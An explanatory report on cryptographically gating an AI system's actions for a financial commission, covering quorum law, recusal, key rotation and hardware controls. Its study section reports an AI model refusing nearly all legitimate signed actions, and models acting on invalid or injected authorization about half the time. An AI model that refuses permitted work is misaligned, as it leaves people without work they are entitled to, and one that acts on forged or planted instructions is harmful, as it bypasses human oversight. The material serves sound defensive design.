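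A conflict can also appear after the vote. RÜ2 (2022), a training journal for German lawyers, reproduces a criminal ruling about a judge who testified in a case after the court had announced its judgment but before signing the written version. Testifying barred the judge from signing, so the court could no longer file the judgment on time, which is a ground for overturning it.

### Refusing a key in one case only

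Suppose C owns shares in Alder Bank and withdraws from case 2026-114. The gate should refuse C's participation statement and ballot in that case, even though both signatures are mathematically valid. It should also discard any statement C signed in the case before withdrawing.

The gate can keep a list of exclusions, each linking a member to a case, rather than delete C from the roster. C has no conflict in the commission's other cases and may be needed for a quorum that same afternoon. The list should also name the bank, because otherwise a clerk could open case 2026-131 about the same bank and let C vote in it.

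Threshold signatures handle recusal from a single case badly. The other members' devices can refuse to sign alongside C, the recused member, but the gate cannot check from the finished signature whether they did. Issuing new shares without C would exclude C from every case that uses the group key.

The recusal statement also has to work with the body's quorum rule. Under an ordinary fixed quorum, C's seat still counts toward the size of the commission but C does not count as taking part, so A and B have no quorum if D and E are absent. Under the FTC's rule, C's seat would not count toward the size either. Delaware company law has long let directors with a conflict count toward a board's quorum. If the commission adopted Delaware's rule, the gate would need separate lists of members for the quorum and the vote. C would be only on the quorum list, and A and B could pass the order by two votes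 out of two.

### Substitute members

When a judge drops out of an American appeals panel, the other two can finish the case, as in *Hupp v. Cook*, or ask for a substitute. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Desimone* (1998), one judge died after the oral argument and the other two decided the appeal. The defendant objected that only one of them belonged to the appeals court, since the other was on loan from a trade court. The court held that two judges from a properly formed panel of three were still a quorum. Under its rules, they could decide alone if they agreed and neither asked for a third judge.

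For the objection itself, one of them did ask for a third judge, and the chief judge appointed himself.

A substitute needs a key that works for only one case. The appointing official can sign a certificate that names the substitute's public key, the case, the seat and an expiry date. The gate accepts the substitute's key in that case and refuses the key of the member being replaced, since otherwise three seats could produce four votes. In *Desimone*, the chief judge would have signed a certificate for his own key. Appointing himself was lawful, but a thief who stole such a key could use it both to authorize a substitute's vote and to cast that vote. Requiring the court clerk to sign the certificate too would reduce this risk.

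The certificate also has to specify whether it covers a rehearing. Retired United States Circuit Judges (2023), in a brief supporting the drug company Novartis, complained about a patent case that a panel had decided 2–1. A judge in the majority then left the bench, and the replacement voted the other way at the rehearing. This reversed the result, although the four judges who had heard the case were evenly split.

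The retired judges accept that a court may add a judge before the first decision if the remaining two disagree. They argue that after a decision, the panel should rehear the case only if both remaining judges agree. Their brief argues one side of a dispute, and the Ninth Circuit has long allowed replacements after a decision, on the ground that a court can amend its opinion until it issues its mandate. If the gate followed the Ninth Circuit's approach, the official who issues certificates could sometimes decide the outcome by choosing the substitute.

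The same brief cites a 2019 Supreme Court ruling that a judge's vote did not count because he had died before his court filed its decision. The gate should therefore check that members hold their seats both when they sign their ballots and when the commission issues the order.

### When everyone is disqualified

Sometimes every member has a conflict of interest. If all five commissioners have their savings at Alder Bank, the exclusion list leaves nobody to vote. Under the rule of necessity, disqualified members may decide a case when nobody else legally can. The US Supreme Court relied on this rule in *United States v. Will* (1980), a dispute about federal judges' pay in which every federal judge had a financial interest.

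The gate could handle this with a signed certificate that suspends the exclusions for one order. The certificate should suspend all five together, because if the commission needed only three members, whoever chose which three to readmit could choose the result. Somebody outside the commission should sign it, because every commissioner has the same conflict. Before signing, that person should confirm that no substitute or other authority could act.

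A body can also choose to leave things as they are. When disqualifications leave the US Supreme Court without a quorum, federal law in many cases requires it to affirm the lower court's judgment, as it would after a tie. This default is reasonable for a court reviewing a freeze, since another court has already considered the case, but much less so for a commission deciding whether to impose one, because doing nothing could let the owners empty the bank.

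### Blocking by withholding or staying away

If an order needs every participant's signature, one member can block the majority by refusing to sign. German judicial panels run this risk because the presiding judge's note covers only a judge who is unable to sign, not one who refuses because they were outvoted. The judges have a legal duty to sign, but a gate that checks signatures cannot enforce that duty.

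The participation test removes this veto from members who have signed in, but members can still block an order by staying away. With a quorum of three, it takes three absentees to block a commission with five members in office, two to block a commission of four, and one to block a commission of three. Each vacancy therefore reduces the number of absentees needed by one.

Legislators openly use absence to prevent a quorum. The Texas House of Representatives has 150 seats and needs 100 members for a quorum. In August 2025, more than 50 Democrats left the state to stop a vote on new electoral districts. They delayed the vote for about two weeks, and the House passed the plan after they returned.

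The mildest response to a member's absence is to record that the member was notified. The secretary signs a notice containing the time of the meeting and the hash of the draft order, which proves that the member had the chance to attend. This may embarrass the member into coming, but it does not create a quorum.

A deadline can be more effective if the law attaches a consequence to silence. Suppose the commission counts everyone who received notice as present whenever too few members turn up for a quorum. With four or five members in office, an order would need three yes votes, so nothing could pass because at most two members would have turned up. With three in office, it would need two, so A and B could act despite C's boycott.

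This fallback seems fair, because the order still needs a majority of everyone in office. Bednar and Phillips describe quorums as a way to prevent a minority from making decisions that the majority would reject, which the fallback still does. But it has to count every absent member as present. If C, D and E were away from a full commission of five and the chair could count only C as present, A and B could pass the freeze by two votes out of three. The fallback would also change the law on quorums, so someone with the authority to change that law has to adopt it.

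The third reply is a certificate of absence, signed by the presiding member, that explains why a colleague is missing. The German note works this way and gives the presiding judge considerable power. On a panel of three, one note reduces the signatures needed from three to two. If the gate accepted two notes, the presiding judge could issue the judgment alone.

A judge's absence can also affect the vote. When a German panel corrects the facts in a judgment and one of the original judges is unavailable, the presiding judge's vote breaks a tie. On a three-judge panel, a presiding judge who certifies that one colleague is unavailable could therefore win a disagreement with the other.

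With a false certificate, the commission's chair could hide a no vote and turn a 2–2 tie into a 2–1 victory, just as a dishonest clerk could. The gate should therefore never let a certificate override a member's own signed statement. It should also require a second signature from a member who voted the other way, and limit how many signatures certificates can replace. Austria has a narrower rule, under which a colleague may sign for a presiding judge only if that judge is permanently unable to sign.

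The gate can also immediately send a copy of the certificate to the member reported absent and accept a signed reply contradicting it. The reply may come too late to prevent a freeze, but the chair's signature on a false certificate would make the deception easy to prove.

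## Checking the order before the AI acts

When the file for Alder Bank is complete, something has to check it before any payment stops. The AI model could read the signatures and decide whether to act. A gate outside the model could block every action that lacks a valid order, which is the arrangement assumed so far. Or the chip that runs the model could be built not to run without a valid order. The three options differ most in who can switch the check off.

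### Three places for the check

The text "signed by A, B and C" only describes three signatures, and a language model that reads it has not verified any of them. The model can call a program to check them mathematically, but whether it runs the program and acts on the result still depends on the model's behavior. The company that trains the model and the operator who writes its instructions can both change that behavior. An outsider may also be able to change it by planting a persuasive message in a document the model reads.

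A gate takes the choice away from the model, but how hard it is to bypass depends on where it is placed. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), the base protocol for the EP-QUORUM draft, distinguishes two positions. An operator who controls the code can bypass a gate placed between the AI and the credentials it uses, but if the gate is part of the system that carries out the action, only whoever controls that system can bypass it.

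If the gate runs on the commission's own servers, an administrator there could disable it, or take the commission's credentials and send a freeze instruction directly. Moving the gate into Alder Bank's payment system would stop the administrator, but the bank's owners could then ignore a genuine freeze, because the gate can't force anyone to carry out a valid order. The best place is probably the central system that settles payments between banks, which neither the administrator nor the owners control.

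A check in the chip is harder to remove than either, but it is also much less precise, because a chip performs arithmetic with little information about what the arithmetic is for.

| Where the check runs | What it can refuse | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | Whatever the model recognizes as unauthorized | The developer, the operator, and anyone whose text misleads the model |
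| A gate in front of the AI's credentials | Actions that use those credentials | The operator's administrators |
| A gate in the system that performs the action | Every action of that kind, whoever requests it | Whoever runs that system |
| The chip | Running the model at all, or beyond set limits | Whoever can sign the chip's firmware, and attackers who can tamper with the hardware |

### Models that act on invalid proofs

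*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested the first two options against each other. The researchers gave language models simulated office tasks, each with one protected action that needed authorization, such as paying a $100 expense claim. The model could request the action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing.

Each task came in two versions, one in which the expense had been approved and one in which it had not. The model received the same text in both, so it had no way to tell them apart. This design shows when a new detail in the text has made a model more trusting but no better at detecting the truth, because the model then acts more often in both versions.

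The researchers used four models, though not all in every experiment, and several signing policies. One policy required a single signer, another required two particular signers, and a third accepted any two of three.

The experiment most relevant to the gate tested each model on 240 cases in which the claim was false and its proof of authorization was invalid.

| Model | Requested the action anyway | Share | Let through by the gate |
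|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0.8% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 125 | 52.1% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 130 | 54.2% | 0 |

The zeros in the last column were expected, because the researchers built the gate to reject every invalid proof. The main finding is in the models' requests, which show that two of the four models would have paid out about half the time without the gate. After each of the 257 refusals, the researchers showed the model the true record, and it took a safe step instead.

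A commission has reason to keep the gate even if it buys a model that does as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude did in the study. In an experiment without a gate, Nemotron acted on unsigned false claims in 50% of trials. This fell to 0% when the text presented the source's identity as verified, and rose to 83.3% when the text carried extra metadata that gave nobody any authority. Llama acted on 98.3% of the unsigned false claims. Some models pass today, but a model's own judgment isn't a reliable check if irrelevant wording can change the result this much.

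Models can also react only to defects that are visible in the text. Three of the four became much less likely to act when somebody reused an out-of-date proof, because the text included the dates. A model can't recognize a forged signature by reading it, because a forgery looks like any other string of characters.

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, report a similar preliminary result for robots. The models planning the robots' actions followed injected changes to their missions in 109 of 240 trials, and a gate that compared each action with the signed mission rejected all 109.

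### Valid signatures on a false claim

The gate has no defence against signers who lie. Zhu and colleagues define the "authority cut" as the smallest group of signers that can satisfy the policy, which is one signer for a single-signer policy and two for a 2-of-3 policy. In a test with Llama, every false claim got through when the attacker controlled exactly that many signers, and none did when the attacker controlled fewer.

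The example commission is slightly weaker than you would expect from its signature count. The participation test requires at least three signers, but two dishonest commissioners can be enough, because an honest C who attends and votes no supplies the third signature. If A and B falsely tell C that Alder Bank is insolvent, the freeze will go ahead even if C sees through the lie and votes no. The law has the same weakness.

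The signatures on an order can also remain valid after the facts behind it no longer hold. A gate can confirm that the order has not expired, but the bank's position may have changed since the vote.

Zhu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, combining signature checks with an independent check of the facts. For a freeze, software could compare the order with the central bank's record of Alder Bank's reserves. The gate should not refuse an order on that basis, because the commission has the legal power to decide whether a bank is in trouble. But the AI system could alert all five commissioners that the order and the record do not match. This would partly restore the old operations desk's check, in which staff called back about orders that seemed odd.

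### When the model will not act on a good order

A model can also fail by ignoring a genuine order. In another of the experiments, Claude took only 0.8% of the legitimate actions under the 2-of-3 policy. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a possible loss of usefulness.

Claude was reluctant to act on any claim under this policy, true or false. The 2-of-3 rule itself is probably not the cause, since Llama completed every legitimate action under such a rule in a separate experiment. When the attacker controlled two signers, Claude acted on 3.3% of false claims, compared with 33.3% when the policy required two particular signers. It seems to have been so cautious about this kind of proof that it was safe but nearly useless.

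The uselessness could be expensive for the commission. One remedy is to have ordinary software hold the payments once the gate has accepted the order, and to use the model only for work that needs judgment, such as spotting owners' withdrawals disguised as wages.

The study has substantial limits. The tasks were synthetic and no real money moved, so the percentages don't predict how often an AI system in a real agency would act on a bad proof. The test with compromised signers covered only Llama, because Claude and Nemotron failed a preliminary test. The researchers acknowledge that this preliminary test excluded some well-formed cautious answers. An attempt to test the whole chain from message to action failed its quality checks and produced no usable result. The guarantee about the gate assumes that every route to the action passes through it, nobody has tampered with it, and the signers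 control their keys independently.

### EP-QUORUM, check by check

Schrock's EP-QUORUM draft is one of the more detailed public descriptions of such a gate, but it has no official standing. Anyone can post a draft with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). This one comes from a single company, EMILIA Protocol, and no IETF group backs it. The September 2026 version expires in March 2027.

In this scheme each approver signs separately with a personal device, and the gate applies the following checks:

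| Check | What the gate requires | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and roster | Both match copies that the gate obtained independently | A forger supplying a friendlier list of approvers |
| Same action | Every signature covers the same hash | A clerk moving A's approval to a different bank |
| Distinct people | Nobody counts twice, and whoever proposed the action does not count | A approving twice |
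| Distinct keys | Every signature comes from a different key | One device posing as both A and B |
| Threshold | At least the required number of approvals | A and B acting without a third approver |
| Time window | Every signature falls within a set period of the first, by default 15 minutes | An attacker getting one approval today and working on the next person for weeks |

The gate blocks the action if any check fails or if it meets anything it does not recognize. The software that collects the signatures runs similar checks as each one arrives, but the gate repeats them all at the end so that its decision does not depend on the collector's checks.

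The distinct-key check catches one key under two names, but not two keys controlled by the same person. The time window relies on times written into the signed messages, which could be false, so the gate also needs its own clock to enforce expiry. An independently obtained roster is only as reliable as whoever maintains it, so the base protocol does not let the company that runs the approval service be the sole authority for the roster. Otherwise, that company could register its own key under a commissioner's name.

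The base protocol guards against mixing votes from different meetings. Suppose A votes for a freeze on Monday but the motion fails, and on Tuesday B and C support an identical motion that A now opposes. A dishonest clerk might combine A's signature from Monday with B's and C's from Tuesday. In Schrock, the recipient prevents this by issuing a random value for each attempt, which every approver signs. The one-time number in the Alder Bank order can prevent it too, if the commission changes the number for every vote.

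EP-QUORUM also has an ordered mode, which would suit Britain's double lock on surveillance warrants. In its strict form, the second person signs a hash that includes the first person's signature, so the judge's approval could not have come before the minister's. Earlier versions of the draft linked only the texts to be signed, so somebody could prepare them in advance and have them signed in reverse order. Schrock fixed this flaw in the current version but has no formal proof of the new method. The three test programs that check it all come from the same team.

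### Where it fits a court or commission badly

EP-QUORUM was plainly designed for company approvals, such as releasing a large payment, and several of its rules would change how a collegial body decides.

The draft sets a fixed number of approvals, which cannot match the example commission's decision rule. It has nothing like a participation statement, so C cannot attend, disagree and still count towards the quorum.

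Its treatment of disagreement is worse. Under the base protocol, an approver can sign a denial, and a denied request can never become approved. This makes sense for a bank transfer, where one manager's suspicion is reason enough to stop, but a court acts despite dissent. If two judges vote to lift the freeze and the third signs a denial, the request fails, and the third judge would deny a new request too. The dissenter could avoid blocking the majority by signing nothing, but then the file would not record the dissent.

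Barring the proposer from approving makes sense when an AI agent proposes an action and people review it. On a commission, though, the member who moves a motion normally votes on it too. If B were listed as the proposer, the gate would discard B's vote, so the clerk or the AI system would have to be the formal proposer.

The 15-minute window would defeat the SEC's practice of voting one member after another, although an organisation can set a longer one.

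A commission could still use much of the design by keeping the checks on the policy, the roster, the action, the people and the keys, and replacing the fixed threshold with the participation test. A no vote would then count as an ordinary ballot rather than a denial.

### Rubber-stamping

Adding approvers does not help if they all sign without reading. Schrock warns that it can even hurt, because each person in a large group may feel that the decision is somebody else's responsibility. The draft therefore restricts this kind of approval to rare actions with serious consequences, and recommends tracking how long people take to sign and how often they refuse.

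It also recommends recording when each approver received, first opened and signed a request. Whoever relies on the approvals may then discount one that came implausibly soon after the approver opened the request. A commissioner who signed a 40-page freeze order four seconds after opening it probably didn't read it on that device.

A member who votes within seconds may have read the order on paper the night before. A gate that discarded quick votes would add a minimum reading time that the law does not contain, and would let whoever keeps the timing records remove votes by altering the records. Schrock notes that these records come from the operator and should be distrusted unless somebody signs them. They are better suited to a later review, where an inspector might notice that D has signed every order this year in under ten seconds and has never voted no.

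Schrock also warns against confusing human approval with combined key shares. If a system rebuilds a secret from any three of five shares, the result proves only that somebody combined three shares, not that three people looked at the action. Three computers could combine the shares without any of the five commissioners taking part.

The same caution applies to threshold signatures, even though they never rebuild the key. A group signature is evidence of human approval only if each device waits for its owner to approve the order before using its share, and the gate cannot check this from the finished signature. The hospital prototype from Bakhtina and colleagues, for example, produced its group signatures automatically.

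### Rules built into the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a proposal for putting checks next to the AI chip. *Part II* of a three-part report for the British research agency ARIA (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that monitors what the chip is doing and can block it. A protective enclosure reveals tampering or, in a stronger version, permanently disables the chip when somebody breaks in.

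The rules must be changeable because nobody can predict what AI will need in five years. But if one company or government could change them alone, it could impose whatever limits it liked on everyone else's chips. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that the processor accept new rules only if k of n approvers sign them. Their sample code hashes the update, ignores unknown and repeated signers, checks each signature with that signer's own public key, and accepts the update when the count reaches k. Although the proposal is for specialized hardware, its k-of-n rule needs only separate signatures and a simple counter, not threshold cryptography.

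Larger changes could need larger majorities. With seven approvers, for example, five might have to sign a change to the whole system and four a change to one number within a permitted range. The chip must then determine the type of each change itself, because the label on an update could be false. This check is especially important for updates that change who approves later ones, since four approvers could otherwise remove the other three by labeling the change a small adjustment.

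Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider in *Part III* how this might work between countries. In their basic design, the approvers are major states or blocs, and all of them must sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, and a chip with expired rules locks down, so owners have to install updates they might prefer to ignore. To stop one approver from using its veto to extract concessions, a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the existing rules.

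Choosing how many approvers must sign an extension is hard. If one signature is enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three approvers must sign, any two can threaten to withhold their signatures and let the third's chips lock down. Aarne and Petrie suggest making chips report which rules they are running, and giving each approver a signing device that numbers its signatures so that it cannot approve two conflicting versions. They also describe a fallback that lets expired chips do small computations, though they expect this to be very hard to build at first.

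When the freeze in the Alder Bank order expires, the bank goes back to normal, but when a chip's rules expire, the AI stops. A group that wants it stopped therefore only has to refuse to renew the rules. If the commission controlled its AI system this way, a 2–2 tie on renewal would shut the system down. That might be right for an experimental weapon, but it would make little sense for a system that monitors every bank in the country.

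Aarne and Petrie also discuss replacing unanimity with a k-of-n vote, but doubt that major states would accept it unless they held enough votes to block a change. They say blocking takes n − k votes, but it takes n − k + 1. If a change needs four of five votes to pass, the other four votes can pass it over the objection of a state with one vote, so that state needs two votes to block it.

### What a chip check can do for a commission

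FlexHEG rules cover things a chip can measure, such as how much computation went into training a model or which chips may exchange data. A guarantee processor could not easily distinguish a freeze on Alder Bank from a freeze on another bank. The most useful order a commission or court could give a chip would be to stop running a particular model altogether. A gate would handle orders about individual banks.

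The hardware is also years away from wide use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development, from when a manufacturer starts work. Changing the firmware, the low-level code on existing chips, would be faster. New firmware could, for instance, require a chip to have a fresh licence every few months to keep running.

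But firmware changes generally need the manufacturer's signature, so its cooperation would be essential and its signing key would become a very attractive target. Somebody with physical access might not need the key. On chips without the right protection, briefly disturbing the voltage during the signature check can make an invalid signature pass. A commission that rents computing power in somebody else's data centre would have to trust the enclosure, the guards or both.

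### A parliamentary majority as M of N

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another check outside the model, a simple "rule enforcement module" between the AI and the machinery it controls. The module compares every command with a set of signed rules. If a command breaks a rule, the module replaces it with a safe one, blocks it or makes the AI try again. People sign these general rules in advance, whereas the commission signs an order for one case.

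The researchers tested a small prototype by asking GPT-4o-mini to find routes across grid maps without leaving the road. Without the module, the model succeeded on 90% of the 3×3 maps and 10% of the 7×7 maps. When the module rejected illegal moves until the model found a legal one, the model succeeded every time. The module also refused to load a rules file that had been altered. This is decent evidence that the mechanism works for a rule as clear as "stay on the road".

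The paper also contains a formal proof that the AI cannot defeat the module, however intelligent it is. The proof assumes that nobody attacks the hardware and that people can write adequate rules, though writing such rules is the hardest part of a regulator's job.

For extra security, the paper suggests requiring any M of N authorized people to sign the rules, and compares this to a parliamentary majority vote. Its proof covers only a single rule-signing key, and it does not analyse the M-of-N version.

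The comparison doesn't work for an ordinary parliamentary vote, for the same reason that a fixed threshold doesn't work for the example commission. In the Texas House, which has 150 seats and a quorum of 100, a bill that needs a majority of those voting can pass with 51 votes when 100 members vote, but needs 76 when all 150 do.

| Vote, yes–no | Passes? | M = 76 | M = 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76–74 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
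| 51–49 | Yes | Refuses | Accepts |
| 51–99 | No | Refuses | Accepts |

M-of-N signing is a fair match only for a parliament that requires a fixed number of yes votes, such as a majority of all seats.

Setting M to 76 would also make old rules hard to remove. Suppose the House adopts a rule for AI systems by 80 votes to 70 and repeals it a year later by 51 to 49. The repeal is lawful, but the new version of the rules has only 51 signatures, so the module would keep enforcing the repealed rule.

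In the design by Wang and colleagues, each signer keeps a private key on a USB device and plugs it into an offline terminal, which hashes the rules and sends the hash to the device. The key never leaves the device, but the device receives only the hash, so it cannot show signers which rules they are signing. If all the signers used the same terminal and somebody had tampered with it, they could all approve the wrong rules, much as Bybit's three signers approved a theft. Requiring more signatures would not fix this weakness, though keeping the terminal offline makes tampering less likely.

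## Issuing and replacing keys as membership changes

Every check on a signed order relies on the roster, so the commission has to control how keys are added and removed.

### Enrolling a new member

Suppose A's term ends and F takes over the seat. Before F can sign, a registrar has to confirm that F holds the office, which a passport does not show. An FTC commissioner, for example, needs the president's nomination, the Senate's confirmation and an oath. The Senate confirmed Rebecca Slaughter on 26 April 2018 and she took the oath on 2 May, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2025), a collection of papers from a later lawsuit over her removal. A registrar who relied only on the Senate vote would have given her a working key six days too early.

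F's own device should then make the key pair, and the private key should never leave it. If the IT department made the key and handed it over, it could keep a copy, and nobody could tell its signatures from F's. The registrar gives the device a random number to sign, and a valid signature proves that the device holds the private key matching the submitted public key. F also reads out the hash of the public key from the device's screen while the registrar compares it with the draft roster entry. Without that comparison, somebody could substitute another key before F's reaches the roster.

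A second official, preferably from another institution, should watch all this and sign the entry too. Otherwise a single dishonest registrar could enrol an accomplice as F.

### The Ronin theft

Different keys can still have the same controller. The game company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for Axie Infinity, and a "bridge" let players move money between Ronin and the larger Ethereum network. Each withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that confirm transactions. On 23 March 2022 an attacker forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital dollar, together worth more than $500 million.

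Ronin's official postmortem, *Back to Building* (2022), explains that Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. The attacker got into the company's network through one employee and from there reached all four.

The fifth validator belonged to a separate organisation, Axie DAO. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had so many users that it asked Axie DAO for help, and Axie DAO let the company sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Three months later the attacker used it to get the fifth signature.

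Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the first public notice, lists five private keys as hacked. But both accounts explain that the attacker got Axie DAO's signature through a Sky Mavis server. The attacker may never have held the fifth key, since permission to have a key sign is as good as holding it.

What matters is the smallest number of independent controllers whose keys together reach the threshold:

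| Arrangement | Signatures needed | Organisations to break into |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 5 of 9 | 2 |
| With Axie DAO's old permission still open | 5 of 9 | 1 |
| After the theft, with the permission closed | 8 of 9 | At most 5 |

The last row assumes that Sky Mavis still ran four validators and that a different organisation ran each of the others. If some of those shared an owner, the number would be lower.

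Sky Mavis called the small number of validators the root cause, and planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. Adding validators helps if other organisations run them. But if Sky Mavis had run 11 of 21 and the bridge had needed 11 signatures, an attacker could still have got them all by breaking into one company.

A commission could end up in the same position because staff were trying to help. If the chair's office keeps the signing devices of A, B and C because those members travel a lot, one person in that office can produce three participation statements and two yes votes. The gate will receive signatures from three keys belonging to three people. The commission should forbid any office from holding more than one member's device. It should also list every permission to use a member's key and give each permission an end date that the device enforces.

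Sky Mavis noticed the theft only after six days, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The gate could shorten such a delay by notifying every member of each order it accepts, so B would learn immediately of an order that B never signed.

### Changing the roster or changing the shares

With separate signatures, replacing A with F means issuing a new roster that lists F's key instead of A's. A's old key can still make mathematically valid signatures, but the gate rejects them, so the commission does not have to trust A to delete the key. The main difficulty is getting the new roster to every gate that uses it.

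With a threshold signature, the members have to issue new shares. The three judges hold the shares 10, 2 and 5, which lie on the line 7 + 3x modulo 11, and any two shares recover the secret 7. Judges 1 and 2 retire and successors take over their positions, while judge 3 stays. The new line is 7 + 5x, which gives the shares 1, 6 and 0 (0 is a valid share). The secret is still 7, so the group public key is still 13 and no gate needs updating.

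The retiring judges can hand over the key without putting it together. *Pivot* (2026), which designs a threshold system for servers that jointly compute a secret function, describes the method:

1. Each retiring judge multiplies the old share by its usual weight. Judge 1 gets 2 × 10 = 20, which leaves 9 modulo 11. Judge 2 gets −1 × 2 = −2, which also leaves 9. The two nines add up to 18, which leaves 7.
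2. Each hides that 9 in a new random line. Suppose Judge 1 picks 9 + x and Judge 2 picks 9 + 4x.
3. Each privately sends every new holder one point on the line.
4. Each new holder adds the two numbers.

| Position | From Judge 1 | From Judge 2 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

A resentful judge could sabotage the handover. If Judge 2 started from 5 instead of 9, the new shares would belong to the secret 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves 3 after division by 11, and the new panel's signatures would fail verification against the old public key. Judge 2's numbers would still all lie on one line, so checking for that would not reveal the sabotage. *Pivot* therefore requires each old holder to prove that the new line starts from the right value.

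The same method can change the threshold or the number of holders. Running key generation again would also give the new panel working shares, but for a different key.

### Old shares that still work

If both retired judges kept their old shares, they can still combine them to recover the whole group key. They calculate 2×10 − 1×2 = 18, which leaves 7 when divided by 11, and 7 is the key. They could then sign orders on their own, and the gate could not distinguish those orders from the new panel's.

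An old share and a new share cannot be combined to recover the key. If Judge 1 combined an old share with the new share of the judge at position 2, they would calculate 2×10 − 1×6 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, and 3 is not the key.

Proactive secret sharing uses this mismatch as a defence. The holders replace their shares regularly even when nobody leaves, so a thief has to steal enough shares from one period. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* describes a version in which each holder makes a random sharing of zero, sends everyone a piece, and adds the pieces received to their current share. To get from 7 + 3x to 7 + 5x, the judges could use the lines 5x, 9x and 10x, which add up to 24x, or 2x modulo 11. Judge 1's share becomes 10 + 2 = 12, or 1 modulo 11.

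The proposal's claim that old shares become useless after a refresh is true only if fewer than t shares from the same period survive. The method therefore depends on people and devices erasing their old shares, including from backups, and nobody can prove that they have not kept a copy.

The danger remains even when members are replaced one at a time. Suppose a commission with a 3-of-5 threshold replaces A in 2027, B in 2028 and C in 2029, and issues new shares of the same key each time. If A, B and C all kept their 2026 shares, they can rebuild the key in 2029 and issue orders as the commission.

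The best protection is probably to keep each member's key share on a device that never reveals it, even to the member, and that the commission collects and destroys when the member leaves. The commission then depends on the device's manufacturer, and the protection fails if a member reports the device lost.

The group public key has to change if t shares from one period may have survived in the wrong hands, or if anybody may have seen the complete private key. Issuing new shares of the same key doesn't help then, because anyone with the t old shares or the complete key can still sign. For the panel of three, where t is 2, replacing two judges means changing the key unless both hand back their devices. Every gate must then install the new public key, which is the work the threshold signature was meant to avoid. For a small body with regular turnover, this seems a strong argument for separate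 signatures.

### Letting the old members approve the new list

Somebody has to sign the roster, or anyone could replace it by sending the gate a new one. Software distributors have a similar problem when they replace the keys that sign their updates. The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, solves it with a file that lists the trusted keys and how many signatures are required.

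A new version of this list must meet the signature thresholds of both the old version and the new one. If version 1 has a threshold of two and version 2 a threshold of three, version 2 needs signatures from at least two of the old keys and at least three of the new ones. The old keys' signatures show that the change came from people the computer already trusted, and the new keys' signatures show that enough of the new holders can sign.

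A computer that has been offline for a year can start from its last list and check each later version in turn. Each version number must be exactly one higher than the last, so an attacker cannot bring back a roster on which A still had a seat. Lists also expire, which stops an attacker who controls the download site from hiding new versions indefinitely. An expiry date would protect the commission in the same way, but the gate would have to refuse genuine orders if nobody renewed the roster in time.

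Requiring the old keys to sign a new roster makes sense for a software project, where a computer may have no other evidence about who is in charge. But the law determines who sits on a commission, and sitting members normally have no say in who joins them. Suppose A, B and C usually outvote D and E. A's term ends, and the government lawfully appoints F, who is likely to side with D and E. If a new roster needs signatures from three of the five old keys, A, B and C can keep F off it by refusing to sign, since D and E hold only two. A's key would then still work after A had left office, and F would be unable to sign orders.

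Outgoing members should not have this veto. The Update Framework has a more suitable rule for lower-level keys, such as an individual developer's. Whoever delegated trust to the developer can replace the key by signing a new list, without the developer's consent. A commission is similar, since its members' authority comes from whoever appointed them.

*Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)*, a proposed extension to the framework, would instead let a team replace its own keys with enough signatures from the old ones. The team would not need a signature from whoever delegated trust to it, which is convenient when the delegating key is locked in a safe. But on a five-member commission where three signatures are enough, three members could replace the other two members' keys with keys held by people they chose.

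### Who signs the roster

If the president's office alone signed the roster, it could delete a commissioner's key as easily as it could add one. Different institutions should therefore sign for the facts they know:

| Event | Who signs |
|---|---|
| Appointment | The appointing office, and the legislature if it must confirm |
| Oath and enrolment of the key | The official who took the oath, and the registrar |
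| Resignation | The member |
| Death | The civil registry |
| Removal | Whoever has the legal power to remove, subject to the courts |

The gate, or a public office that serves many gates, can then build the roster from these statements. Sitting members could still sign to confirm that they have met F and that F's device works. But F's entry should take effect after a few days even if they refuse, so that they have no veto.

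This is more work than letting the chair's staff edit a list. It also doesn't settle the case in the last row of the table, because people can disagree about whether a removal was lawful.

### Members who leave before the order is issued

A member can lose office after signing but before the order takes effect. One example is Stephen Reinhardt, a judge on the Ninth Circuit, a U.S. federal appeals court, whose vote was at issue in the Supreme Court's *Yovino v. Rizo* (2019). He died on 29 March 2018, and eleven days later the Ninth Circuit issued an equal-pay decision that named him as the author. The opinion was binding on later panels only if his vote counted, because it had the support of six of eleven judges with him and five of the ten living judges without him.

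The Ninth Circuit explained in a footnote that the judges had finished voting and settled their opinions before one of them died. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because judges can generally change their minds until a decision comes out, and a federal judge's appointment ends at death.

A member can also lose a vote in this way by leaving active service. The Court relied on a 1960 case about Judge Harold Medina, who left regular active service while his court was considering an appeal. His court then decided the appeal three to two, counting his vote. Only active judges could sit in that kind of case at the time, so the Supreme Court threw out the decision.

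Reinhardt's digital signature would have verified in April just as in March, so the gate has to check the roster at issuance as well as at signing. The simplest rule is to treat an order as issued when the gate accepts the file. Suppose A and B vote for the Alder Bank freeze at 17:00 and C votes against it. If B resigns at 17:30 and the file reaches the gate at 18:00, only A and C still count as taking part, and the freeze fails for lack of a quorum. If B instead resigns at 18:30, the freeze stands.

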